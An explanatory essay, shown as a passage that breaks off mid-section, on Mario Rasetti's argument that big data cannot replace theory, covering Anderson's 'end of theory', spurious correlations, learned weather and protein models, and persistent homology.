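# Mario Rasetti on big data, the "end of theory" and the scientific method

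## Who is Mario Rasetti, and what is the "end of theory"?

Mario Rasetti is an Italian theoretical physicist who has argued since about 2014 that large data sets yield understanding only within a mathematical theory. The opposite view goes back to June 2008, when Chris Anderson, then editor of the American technology magazine Wired, published "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete". His end-of-theory thesis is that, with enough data, correlations can replace models, hypotheses and causal explanation. Such data, now called big data, come in sets too large and varied for older methods. They often accumulate as a by-product of other activity, such as phone calls, web searches and card payments, rather than through experiment.

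Rasetti's background is in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives bulk properties of matter, such as temperature and pressure, from the motions of its particles. According to a speaker's biography, The Innovation Group's *Mario Rasetti*, he also works on quantum information and computation and on big data, and won the 2011 Majorana Prize for field theory, the physics of quantities that have a value at every point of space. He is emeritus professor at the Politecnico di Torino, where he founded the doctoral school, and president of the ISI Foundation, a private research centre in Turin that dates from 1983. The foundation now focuses on data science, and its tools include statistical physics, network science and artificial intelligence. Rasetti can lead this work and still insist on theory because he objects only to the hope that data alone can provide understanding.

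### Anderson's argument

Anderson started from the statistician George Box's maxim that essentially all models are wrong but some are useful. A model leaves things out, so it is strictly speaking false, but it may still predict well. Anderson then added an update, which he credited to Peter Norvig, Google's research director: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them."

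His evidence was Google, whose search engine ranked web pages by the links that led to them. The ranking worked without anyone reading a page or explaining why others linked to it. In *Wired's theory*, a critic of the article quotes its key sentence: "No semantic or causal analysis is required." Semantic analysis would determine what a page means, and causal analysis would explain why readers prefer it.

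Anderson then moved from web pages to people. In a passage that Kevin Kelly quoted on his blog, The Technium, he dismissed every theory of human behaviour, from linguistics to sociology. He argued that nobody knows why people do what they do, but companies can now track and measure what they do very closely, and that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

Anderson's last step was to extend the argument to all of science. He described scientists as picturing a system in their minds, turning the picture into a testable model and running experiments to confirm or refute it. They also learn early not to mistake a correlation for a cause. (The description appears in CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a scornful reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.) Anderson thought petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) made all this unnecessary. "Correlation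 is enough," he wrote, in words that Kelly also quoted. He argued that researchers can stop looking for models, load the numbers into the world's biggest computing clusters and let statistical algorithms look for patterns.

He took shotgun sequencing as an example from biology. A laboratory breaks DNA into many random fragments and reads them all, and a computer then puts them in order by their overlaps. The method succeeds through massive computation, but it also relies on the assumption that fragments sharing a long enough stretch of letters come from the same place in the genome. That assumption can fail in genomes with many repeats.

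Norvig never said the line about succeeding without models. He recounts in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* that Wired's fact-checkers asked him about a version of it before publication. He sent them Box's original line instead, and added that if the model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn one quickly from the data and save a person the labour of deriving one. Norvig was suggesting another way to get models, but the magazine presented his remark as a claim that we can do without them. He calls the printed version "a silly statement". He also says that when he asked Anderson about the article later that summer, Anderson replied, "I was going for a reaction."

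So no one, including Anderson, may ever have believed the thesis in its strongest form. But Rasetti and Emanuela Merelli of the University of Camerino observe in their book chapter *Topological Field Theory of Data* that the notion has passed from the popular imagination into the research practices of companies, governments and academics. Because the idea is so widely used, it deserves an answer whether or not Anderson meant it.

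### Correlation, theory and complex systems

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. A falling barometer correlates with storms, so a sailor can use it to predict them without understanding air pressure. But pushing the needle back up will not calm the sea, because the drop in pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. One thing causes another when changing the first changes the second, so anyone who wants to alter an outcome, rather than just predict it, needs to know the cause. Google's use of links is a good example for Anderson because a searcher mostly wants a prediction of which page they will like. Even so, links became a weaker predictor once site owners learned that they raise a page's rank and began to plant them.

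A theory of a phenomenon is a set of principles that explains why something behaves as it does, such as Newton's mechanics for the planets. A model is narrower and describes a particular case, usually with numbers that come from data. Norvig shows how the two are related with a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips. The model gives a 51.3% chance of heads on the next flip. It rests on a small theory that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect coin flips. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration applies far more widely, since the same short formula covers falling objects, the orbit of the moon and the flight of a spacecraft. Rasetti also wants a more unusual kind of theory, a theory of data, which would be a general mathematical account of the structure of data sets, whatever phenomenon they record.

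In machine learning, a computer sets the numbers in a model by working through examples. Norvig's example is a spelling corrector. It needs no rules from linguists, but its designers still assume that a word depends on the words just before it, that word frequencies stay stable over time, and that small typing errors are more common than large ones. Rasetti briefly described the method in an interview, Start Magazine's *Vi spiego perché l'IA presenta grossi limiti* (2025), as taking a sample of the data, checking it for tendencies, and extending any it shows to the whole set. The last step fails if the sample does not resemble the rest of the data.

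A complex system consists of many different, interacting parts, and studying the parts one by one does not explain its overall behaviour. Rasetti's favourite example for a lay audience is a flock of starlings, which turns together although no bird has a plan for the flock. His chapter with Merelli uses the cortex of the brain, where the problem is to get from a description of neurons to a description of thinking. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex in this sense, because a watchmaker can explain it part by part.

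Ergodicity is the least familiar of Rasetti's terms. Over time, an ergodic system visits every state open to it, each in proportion to its probability; Rasetti uses the case where all states are equally likely. If you shuffle three cards many times, each of the six possible orders will come up about a sixth of the time. Physicists make a similar assumption about the molecules in a gas, which lets them calculate averages without tracking individual molecules. In *The Topological Field Theory of Data*, Rasetti and Merelli (2015) deny that complex systems, especially societies, behave this way. A bankrupt firm, for example, does not return to business just because enough time passes.

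On their account, societies also lack other conditions that statistical mechanics relies on. A gas has a practically infinite number of identical particles, and an experimenter who restores the starting conditions gets the same result. The members of a society are finite in number, all different, and have their own strategies, and usually nobody can rerun the society under controlled conditions. Researchers are left with data, the record of a history that happened once. A specialist in statistical mechanics should therefore find big data both attractive and troubling, because it looks like the raw material for a new theory of the same kind, but the assumptions that made the old one work are missing.

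### Where Rasetti has made his case

Of Rasetti's texts and talks on the subject, only his chapter with Merelli discusses the Wired article. It is the opening chapter of a volume on complex systems published by Cambridge University Press (Rasetti and Merelli, 2016). In a passage of about a page, they give the magazine's name and the title "The End of Theory" and call the piece an editorial, but they don't name Anderson. Elsewhere Rasetti pursues the same question with no sign of having Anderson in mind.

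Rasetti was already working on the question in February 2014, when his essay "Big Data: the revolution of science and knowledge" appeared in the *Efficiency increases growth* issue of Oxygen, a magazine of the energy company Enel. In it he writes, much as Anderson might have, that the availability of data, more than new discoveries or theories, now drives science. But he then places the laws and regularities of behaviour inside the data, where somebody still has to find them. He also notes that much of this data does not come from planned, repeatable experiments, a point he repeats in nearly everything he has written since.

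Later in 2014 he spoke at DICE2014, a workshop on spacetime, matter and quantum mechanics. A physics blogger described the talk on 3 October in *The topological structure of big data*. Rasetti proposed studying the shape of large data sets, and said the method could distinguish brain scans of people who had taken a drug from those of people on a placebo, although the images looked identical to the naked eye. The 2015 paper came out of this workshop. Its opening pages do not mention Wired. The Cambridge chapter repeats them almost word for word after a new philosophical introduction, which contains the reply to the editorial.

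Rasetti has also presented the subject to wider audiences. His slides for the Italian banking association, *Big Data, between science and society*, are undated but cite an estimate from 2014. They include the name Anderson next to the motto "more is different". This is the physicist P. W. Anderson, who used the phrase to mean that large collections of parts behave in ways the parts do not. Chris Anderson borrowed the phrase for large collections of data. In an undated talk at the BergamoScienza festival, reported by L'Eco di Bergamo, Rasetti compared the arrival of big data with the invention of printing. At an event of the business school Class Academy in Rome on 13 February 2018, he called data "the nuclear physics of our days" (Adriano, 2018).

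*Il dato è tratto* (Rasetti, 2019), an essay written for the physics magazine Asimmetrie, comes close to Anderson and Wired's subject but mentions neither of them. Rasetti observes that, for the first time, scientists are working with data that do not come from their own experiments or measurements and that belong to large companies. Repeatability, long a condition for trusting data, is becoming less certain.

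Since then he has turned to artificial intelligence. He discusses it in the Start Magazine interview of November 2025 and in Rasetti (2026), a brief for the Luiss university in Rome dated 9 February 2026, in *AI: lavori in corso*. In both he calls AI a practice and not yet a science, and complains that machines find correlations but cannot tell which are causal. This is the same dispute as the one over Anderson's thesis, though he again does not name Anderson. On 27 May 2026 he opened a conference of the publisher Class Editori in Milan by warning that knowledge, and the data AI relies on, are now in private hands.

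### His figures for the growth of data

Rasetti likes to stress to audiences how much data there is, but the figures he has given over the years are inconsistent. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, and a yottabyte is 1,000 zettabytes.

| Year and source | Amount of data | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, Oxygen | 1.7 million billion bytes a minute (about 0.9 zettabytes a year) | More socio-economic data every two days than in all earlier history |
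| 2015, Rasetti and Merelli | 4 zettabytes in 2013 | 40% a year; a yottabyte in four years |
| 2018, Adriano | No figure | The total doubles in a year; in ten years' time, every 12 hours |
| 2019, Rasetti | "Hundreds of zettabytes" in 2018 | The total doubles in about a year; in 2025, every 12 hours |
| 2026, Rasetti | 750 zettabytes in 2025 | The doubling time is nearing less than 24 hours |

The 2015 claim, which Rasetti repeated in the Cambridge chapter and on the slides for the bankers, is arithmetically wrong. Four zettabytes growing by 40% a year become 4 × 1.4⁴, or about 15 zettabytes, after four years. At that rate, the volume would reach a yottabyte after a little over 16 years, in about 2029. Reaching a yottabyte in four years would require the volume to quadruple every year.

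In the 2019 essay, Rasetti equates the "hundreds of zettabytes" of 2018 with 80 million times the contents of the Library of Congress. But the slides put 4 million Libraries of Congress into one zettabyte, so 80 million would make only 20 zettabytes. That is almost exactly what 40% growth from 2013 would give. The library comparison is therefore probably right, and the zettabyte figure is probably about thirty times too high.

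The doubling time of 12 hours could not last even a month, because the sixty doublings in that time would multiply all the data in existence by a billion billion. Rasetti's own figure for 2025, 750 zettabytes, was still short of the yottabyte he had expected in the 2010s. Growth from 4 zettabytes in 2013 to 750 in 2025 is fast, but it means that yearly output doubled about every 19 months.

None of this weakens Rasetti's argument about theory, which depends on how the data arise and what sort of system they describe. A record of unrepeatable events in a society of people who differ from one another raises the same difficulty whether it fills 15 zettabytes or a thousand. The numbers matter more to Anderson's argument, which relies on the quantity of data to make theory unnecessary.

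## Why does Rasetti say that data cannot replace theory?

In their Cambridge chapter, Rasetti and Merelli don't lay out their reply to Wired in steps, but it amounts to this argument:

1. Large data sets contain organised information, in the form of correlations that are usually hidden.
2. A machine-learning program predicts from what it has learned in training, and no set of training examples can cover all possible behaviours under all possible inputs.
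3. A pattern is informative only within a context, and it takes mathematics to establish that context.
4. People who want to understand and control the consequences of the data need a conceptual frame.
5. A search for patterns does not supply that frame.
6. So people must go on forming hypotheses, and cannot simply let machines lead them to patterns and trends.

Rasetti and Merelli never state step 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

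The point about training examples is correct, but it applies to theories too. Newton knew of only a few planets and moons when he wrote a law for all masses. Rasetti therefore also needs to claim that a theory extends beyond the known cases more reliably than a fitted pattern does. The chapter gives no argument for this, though experiments on planetary orbits have since tested something close to it. The point about control is sounder, but someone who only wants a forecast can accept it and still not need a theory.

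### Five differences between a gas and a society

According to Rasetti and Merelli, social systems typically violate five assumptions of statistical mechanics, including ergodicity. Together, these violations make a theory of complex systems very hard to develop.

| | Statistical mechanics | Social complex systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodicity | The system visits all accessible states with equal probability | It does not |
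| Number of parts | Practically infinite | Finite, though sometimes large |
| Kind of parts | Identical, and interacting by the same law | All different, each a complex system with its own strategies |
| Laws | Analytic equations describe the motion of the parts | Analytic functions never describe the system, and in some cases perhaps no computable function does |
| Evidence | Repeatable experiments | Data, usually with no controlled repetition |

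The number of parts matters because random variations in an average shrink as the square root of that number grows. These variations are about three parts in a trillion for the 10²³ molecules in a small container of gas, but would be about 1% for a town of 10,000 people, even if the people acted independently.

The condition on laws is the one most directly relevant to data. An analytic function's exact values on any small stretch determine its values everywhere else. If analytic laws govern a system, a small sample can therefore in principle determine the rest, but without such laws there is no guarantee that it can.

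However, "never" is too strong. In his slides *Il ruolo dei modelli e l'approccio Big Data* (2023), the physicist Angelo Vulpiani recalls how Vito Volterra explained a puzzle in the records of Adriatic fishing from 1903 to 1923. Fishing had declined during the First World War, yet some kinds of fish had become scarcer. Volterra reduced the ecosystem to two quantities, plant-eating fish and their predators. He borrowed the interaction between them from the theory of gases, so that a big fish "collides" with a small one and, with some probability, eats it. The resulting pair of simple equations describes the rise and fall of both populations and explains why some fish became scarcer when fishing declined. Volterra found a useful theory even though fish are neither infinite in number nor identical, and nobody can repeat what happened in the Adriatic.

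The five differences also weaken Anderson's argument. If a society does not return to its earlier states, its past is less useful for predicting its future, whether the forecaster uses equations or correlations.

### Who owns the data

Rasetti said in 2019 that repeatability becomes a weaker check when companies own the data, as they often do in the life and social sciences. Even where a study could be repeated, an outsider may lack access to the records or not know how the company made them.

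Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases in the United States from web searches, ran into both problems. Lazer and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Google kept changing its search engine, which affected what people typed. It also never published the search terms behind the estimates, so other researchers could not rebuild the method to find out why it was failing.

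In *La ricerca scientifica nell'era dei Big Data* (2018), the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli makes the related point that analysts need to know how and in what circumstances data were produced before they can judge which interpretations are plausible. She also argues that the scientific value of data is tied to their commercial value. A person's height and weight may interest a doctor, an epidemiologist and a supermarket chain, and each will manage and interpret the figures differently. For Leonelli, much of the context lies outside the numbers, while Rasetti and Merelli hope to establish it by mathematics. She seems to be right, because an analysis of the search counts might have revealed a sudden change, but not that Google's engineers had caused it.

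### How much Rasetti concedes to Anderson

Rasetti does not defend the traditional order in which a scientist forms a hypothesis and then tests it. The chapter says that "in science, methods generally come before theory." Its stated goal, which Anderson could have shared, is a tool that discovers mathematical relations "directly from the observation of data".

Anderson would let statistical algorithms look for any predictive pattern, whereas Rasetti wants to use a theory of data to define beforehand what counts as a pattern. One example is a hole in the data's shape, which persistent homology can detect. So he drops the requirement that a theory of the phenomenon come first and requires a theory of data instead.

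A theory of data is partly compatible with Anderson's view, because Anderson expected large amounts of data and applied mathematics to replace every other tool. But it does not address his provocative claim that nobody needs to know why things happen. A cloud of barometer readings and storm records has the same shape whether low pressure causes storms or storms cause low pressure. The shape may well suggest where to look for an explanation, but it does not provide one.

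### Patterns that must appear by chance

The computer scientist Cristian Calude and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo criticize Anderson more directly. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), they use Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some regularity becomes unavoidable.

Their smallest example uses only the numbers 1 to 9. However you colour each one red or blue, three evenly spaced numbers will share a colour. With the numbers 1 to 8, you can avoid this by making 1, 4, 5 and 8 red and the others blue.

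To see why 9 is enough, suppose that 5 is red and try to avoid any such trio.

- If 4 and 6 are both blue, then 2 must be red (or 2, 4, 6 would be blue) and so must 8 (or 4, 6, 8 would be). But then 2, 5 and 8 are all red.
- If 4 is red, then 3 and 6 must be blue, which forces 9 to be red. Since 5 and 9 are red, 1 must be blue. Since 1 and 3 are blue, 2 must be red, and since 2 and 5 are red, 8 must be blue. Now 6 and 8 are blue, so 7 must be red, and 5, 7 and 9 are all red.
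- If 6 is red, the same argument works in mirror image.

If 5 is blue, the same argument works with the colours swapped. A theorem by Bartel van der Waerden extends the result to any number of colours and to evenly spaced runs of any length, provided the list is long enough. This holds even if coin tosses decide the colours. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, so any large database contains some regularities of a kind that chance alone would produce.

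Their conclusion that most correlations in big data are spurious is harder to accept. Their proof counts all possible strings of digits equally, and nearly all of those are random in the sense that no program can shorten them much. Real databases are not a fair sample of all possible strings. They record photographs, purchases and heartbeats, which have structure, so ordinary software can compress the data.

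The patterns guaranteed by a dataset's size are also surprisingly small. A zettabyte is about 8 × 10²¹ binary digits, and a result Elwyn Berlekamp published in 1968 shows that a string of that length need not contain 68 evenly spaced identical digits. The greater danger is chance correlations that arise from making many comparisons. A database with 1,000 unrelated variables has 499,500 pairs, and about 25,000 of them will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck.

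The standard reply is to test on fresh data. Of those 25,000 pairs, about 1,250 would pass a second independent test, 62 would pass a third and three would pass a fourth. A real relationship would usually keep passing. Calude and Longo say they do not object to data mining itself, only to its use as a replacement for science.

Another approach is to measure how much pattern a data set must contain because of its size alone. In *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2017) took the 435 voting records in a 1984 data set on the US Congress and called two members similar if they differed on at most five of 16 votes. In any group of that size, at least 24.8% of all trios must be uniform, meaning that all three pairs are similar or all three are dissimilar. The actual share was 59%. Pawliuk and Waddell call such an excess "potentially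 meaningful", and they are right to be cautious, because chance can also push the share well above the minimum. If 80% of pairs were similar, for instance, chance alone would make 52% of trios uniform.

Testing on fresh data therefore deals with most of Calude and Longo's objection, but only if the new data come from the same process as the old. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory. Outside it, a real pattern can fail the test because society has changed in the meantime, and a company can alter the measurements, as happened with the flu estimates. Rasetti's point about repeatability is a better objection to Anderson than the theorem.

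### Nonlinearity and many dimensions

Sauro Succi and Peter Coveney, who work on computer simulation in physics and chemistry, doubt that more data will help as much as Anderson expected. When measurements are independent and include few extreme values, the error in an average falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as much data. In *Big Data* (2018), they point out that these conditions often fail in complex systems, where one event often makes the next more likely and extremes are common. For statistics that depend heavily on rare events, they estimate that halving the error could take 256 times as much data.

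Succi and Coveney also object that complex systems are nonlinear, meaning that a small change in the cause can produce a huge change in the effect. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its error. This is easy when the error changes smoothly with the weights, but when it changes abruptly, small inaccuracies in the data can lead to weights that fail on new cases. Succi and Coveney admit that many different sets of weights may work about equally well, and suspect that this explains most of machine learning's successes. They favour combining big data with theory, much as Rasetti does.

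Weather forecasting illustrates the difficulty with many dimensions. One way to forecast without theory is to find a past day like today and see what happened next. Vulpiani calculates that matching one variable to within 5% takes about 20 past cases, and matching ten takes about 20¹⁰, or 10 trillion. At one case a day, the record would have to cover 28 billion years, about twice the age of the universe.

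Forecasters instead turned to physics. In the 1920s, Lewis Fry Richardson proposed calculating the weather from the equations of fluids and heat. This didn't work until the 1950s, partly because his equations were too accurate. They included fast waves that don't matter for the weather but made the calculation unstable, so John von Neumann's group needed simpler equations that left those waves out. Vulpiani uses the story to argue that science depends on knowing what to ignore, and that data alone do not provide this knowledge.

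### Weather and proteins

In 2018 Succi and Coveney named weather forecasting and protein folding as two outstanding problems that were still very hard to model, but machine learning has since transformed both.

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, contains no equations of fluid motion. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained it on 39 years of global records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step to reach ten days. It beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre put its own learned model into daily service in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with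 a model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. At the start of 2026, both services were running learned and physics-based models side by side.

Vulpiani's calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply to these models because they don't forecast by finding a past day that matches today. They learn how the air in one region affects the air nearby over a few hours, so every region on every day provides an example. This works because the same physics holds everywhere, which the designers knew and built into the network.

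Theory also shaped GraphCast's training data. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, which the European Centre fills by combining the observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast learned from the completed record, and its forecasts start from an estimate of the atmosphere's state made in the same way. So far, machine learning has replaced the physical equations more in forecasting than in preparing the data.

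A study of AI weather models supports Rasetti's point about training examples fairly well. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest cyclones from a model's training data, and the model then could not forecast the most violent storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model had some success there, apparently by applying what it had learned elsewhere. It seems that training examples must include every kind of event, though not from every place.

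DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 blind contest, where the organisers held back shapes that laboratories had only just determined, its typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best entry. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on correlations between mutations. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so related proteins from many species contain clues to the shape. But evolutionary theory gave biologists a reason to look for these correlations. The shapes used for training also came mostly from X-ray experiments, which nobody can interpret without the physics of diffraction.

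Newer systems also predict how drugs attach to proteins, but it is less certain that these predictions reflect the underlying physics. Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the amino acids that hold a drug in place, so that the drug should no longer have attached. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems often still put it in the same spot. Progress has been quick, however. In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with drugs and proteins unlike those in the training data.

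These results refute the idea that complexity makes learned prediction hopeless. They are less relevant to Rasetti's main concern, because societies may not follow constant laws as air and proteins do. Learned prediction has a weaker record on social data. In a contest that Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using thousands of variables on more than 4,000 families. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables.

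### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

None of this settles whether a good predictor has found the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this in a case where the law is known. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

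They then gave the model a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A separate program searched for a formula that fitted these predictions and found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and in some the force did not depend on distance. The program found the right law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that had received the true masses and positions.

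The test may be a little unfair. The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit, so the orbits alone could not fully determine the force. Still, this does not explain why the formulas differed so much from sample to sample.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the outcome depends on how the model is built. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of numbered bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. With a memory of 100 past positions, the model encoded the dimensions of each planet's ellipse, as in Johannes Kepler's description of the orbits, but with a memory of only two it encoded the gravitational force almost exactly.

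So a general-purpose network can arrive at Newton's force, but the researchers got it there by limiting its memory to what Newton's mechanics requires. They also had to know about the force to look for it inside the network. Vulpiani makes a similar point about BACON, a program from the 1980s that rediscovered Kepler's third law. Its programmers gave it each planet's distance from the sun and orbital period, whereas Kepler started from positions in the sky and had to work out that distance and period were the quantities to compare.

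The model with the longer memory also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who followed Anderson's advice and chose the model with the best predictions would have kept Kepler's ellipses and discarded Newton's law. This would do no harm for orbits, but Newton's law also explains the tides and the path of a cannonball, which Kepler's ellipses do not. This is the best evidence for a claim missing from Rasetti's argument, that a theory explains more than a pattern does.

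Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The AI would start with good clues, as Einstein did. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's law allows, and by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. If the AI succeeded, it would show that machines can find deep theories, which would count against Rasetti's doubts about them. But it would not support Anderson's "end of theory", because the machine would have passed by producing a theory.

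## What mathematical theory of data does he propose?

Rasetti and Merelli call their proposed theory of data the topological field theory of data. Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many pieces and holes it has. The programme starts from data space, which is the set of data points together with the relations of nearness among them. It would run in five steps:

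1. Join any two data points that lie within a distance η of each other.
2. Fill in the resulting network to make a solid shape.
3. Raise η, and record which holes appear and how long they last.
4. Define a field theory, like those of physics, on the shape.
5. Describe the patterns in the field as a formal language that a simple abstract machine can recognise.

The first three steps make up persistent homology, which other mathematicians developed and existing software can run. Rasetti and Merelli added the last two.

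### From points to holes

Filling in turns three points that are all linked to one another into a solid triangle, four into a solid tetrahedron, and larger groups into their higher-dimensional equivalents. The result is a simplicial complex, a shape built by gluing together points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Its Betti numbers count its separate pieces (b₀) and its holes, including loops (b₁) and enclosed cavities (b₂).

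Take four data points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1.

| Threshold η | Links | Pieces (b₀) | Loops (b₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under √2 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| √2 (about 1.41) and above | The sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

A computer finds the loop by algebra. The corners are labelled A, B, C and D, and the boundary of an edge is defined as its end minus its start, so AB has the boundary B − A. The boundaries of the four sides add to (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) + (A − D) = 0. A chain of edges with zero boundary is called a cycle, and it surrounds a hole unless it is the boundary of something solid.

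At √2 the diagonal AC creates two solid triangles, with boundaries AB + BC + CA and AC + CD + DA. Their sum is the four sides, because CA and AC cancel. The cycle now bounds a solid region, so the hole is gone. In general, Rasetti and Merelli define bₖ as the rank of Zₖ/Bₖ, which is the number of independent k-dimensional cycles minus the number of independent boundaries among them.

Each shape contains the one before it, so you can follow a particular loop as η rises. This is possible because of functoriality, the property that a map from one shape to another also carries the holes of the first to the second. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock argues in *Learning From the Shape of Data* that this property lets the method turn visual intuitions about data into precise descriptions of real systems.

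Rasetti and Merelli treat long-lived holes as possible signal and short-lived ones as noise. To see why, suppose that each corner of the square could be misplaced by up to 0.1. The sides would then be at most 1.2 long and the diagonals at least 1.21, so the loop would still appear. But errors of that size could easily create or destroy a loop that lasted only from 1 to 1.05.

The rule offers less protection against stray points, because one bad record can erase a hole that would survive small errors in every record. A fifth point in the middle of the square would be only 0.71 from each corner, so it would link to all four corners before they linked to one another. Each side of the square would then complete a solid triangle as soon as it appeared, and the loop would never form.

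### Are his reasons for topology good ones?

Rasetti and Merelli give three main reasons for using topology. First, data have no natural coordinates. A customer's record may be a string of numbers, but half of one customer plus half of another is not a customer. They complain that even distinguished authors assume "uncritically" that data form a vector space, in which such sums make sense. Second, theories in physics usually provide a way to measure distance, but theories in the life and social sciences seldom do. Third, people who use data want to know how the data are organised on a large scale, and a network of links does not capture features such as holes.

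The argument about coordinates is right for raw records, but the success of language models shows that machine learning can give good coordinates to data that has no natural ones. These models turn each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjust the numbers during training until they are useful. Adding and subtracting vectors can then give meaningful results. In some systems, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

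The argument about distance is weaker, because somebody still has to decide what counts as near. If you measured the square's width in units a tenth as large, the square would become a rectangle 10 wide and 1 high. Its loop would appear at 10 and vanish at about 10.05, so the change of units would turn signal into noise. The philosopher Andrei Rodin (2025) points out in *'The End of Theory' and the Topological Data Analysis* that the topology comes from a measure of distance on the data.

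In 2015 Rasetti and Merelli called topology "less sensitive to metrics than geometry", which is fair. The holes that appear, and their order, depend only on how the distances rank by size, so squaring every distance would change only the holes' lifetimes. In the Cambridge chapter they strengthened this to "insensitive to metrics", which goes too far. Near the end of the chapter, they themselves say that the weights of the patterns depend on the notion of proximity chosen.

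Filling in the shape makes large-scale features easier to count. But under the rule used here, the network completely determines the shape, so filling it in adds no information. It can even mislead. Rasetti and Merelli want a solid triangle to represent a relation among three people, but three people who have met only in pairs produce the same triangle as three who have all met together.

### A field on the data

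Physicists usually specify the behaviour of a field with an action, a formula that gives a number for each possible history of the field. The equations of motion pick out the histories for which a tiny change leaves that number the same. A gauge group is a set of changes to how the field is described that don't affect how it behaves.

Rasetti and Merelli want the field theory to reproduce the Betti numbers, which they collect in a polynomial, P(z) = b₀ + b₁z + b₂z² + … For the square, P(z) is 4 when η is below 1, then 1 + z while the loop exists, and finally 1. To obtain it, they start from the combinatorial Laplacian, which describes how a quantity such as heat would spread over the shape:

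Δ_d = ∂_{d+1} ∂*_{d+1} + ∂*_d ∂_d

Here ∂_d takes each d-dimensional piece to its boundary, and ∂*_d goes in the other direction, from boundaries to the pieces that they border.

Heat applied to one corner of the square while its loop is open spreads along the sides until all four corners are equally warm, and this even distribution then lasts for ever. A shape has one such lasting distribution for each separate piece, so counting them gives b₀. A current flowing around the loop also lasts, and counting the independent currents that do so gives b₁.

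The heat kernel, e^(−tΔ), describes this spreading, where t is time. Rasetti and Merelli propose it as the "exponentiated action" of their simplest theory, and say that its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is precisely proportional to P(z). That is true only after a long time. For the corners of the square, the trace is 1 + 2e^(−2t) + e^(−4t), which starts at 4 and falls towards 1, the correct value of b₀. The trace for the edges is the same and falls towards b₁.

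Their gauge group combines two groups, one of which is the mapping class group. The mapping class group contains the transformations that preserve the shape's topology, and it counts two of them as the same if one can change gradually into the other. You can gradually undo any rotation of a circle, so every rotation counts as doing nothing, but you can't gradually undo a flip. The mapping class group of a circle therefore has two members.

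The other group is meant to represent what the process behind the data can do. An online order, for example, can go from "placed" to "paid" to "shipped". Rasetti and Merelli draw such steps as arrows and combine them into paths. They don't say exactly how to get a group from these paths, even though every operation in a group must be reversible and some steps, such as shipping a parcel, are not.

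The field theory is then supposed to identify the space that the data came from. Rasetti and Merelli would calculate the Betti numbers of various candidate spaces and choose the one whose numbers match the results of persistent homology. They say that Betti numbers are enough to identify a space that has no twists of a certain kind. This is wrong, because different spaces can have the same Betti numbers. The surface of a doughnut has one piece, two loops and one cavity, and so does a sphere with two hoops attached at a point.

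The candidates are also manifolds, spaces that look flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. A simplicial complex made from data may not be a manifold. Checking whether it is one requires recognising spheres. Rasetti and Merelli note that this problem is undecidable in five or more dimensions, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. They therefore use a looser notion of sameness, which lets shapes shrink and thicken as well as bend and still count as the same.

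A more basic problem is that the simplest version of the field theory only recovers numbers that persistent homology already gives. Only a field that interacts with itself could yield anything new. Rasetti and Merelli expect the patterns in data to emerge as correlations in such a field, but they never write an action for it.

### A language for the patterns

A formal language is a set of strings made from a fixed alphabet. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts the string if it ends in a designated state. Rasetti and Merelli would use the basic transformations in the gauge group as letters, so that a string describes a sequence of changes to the data.

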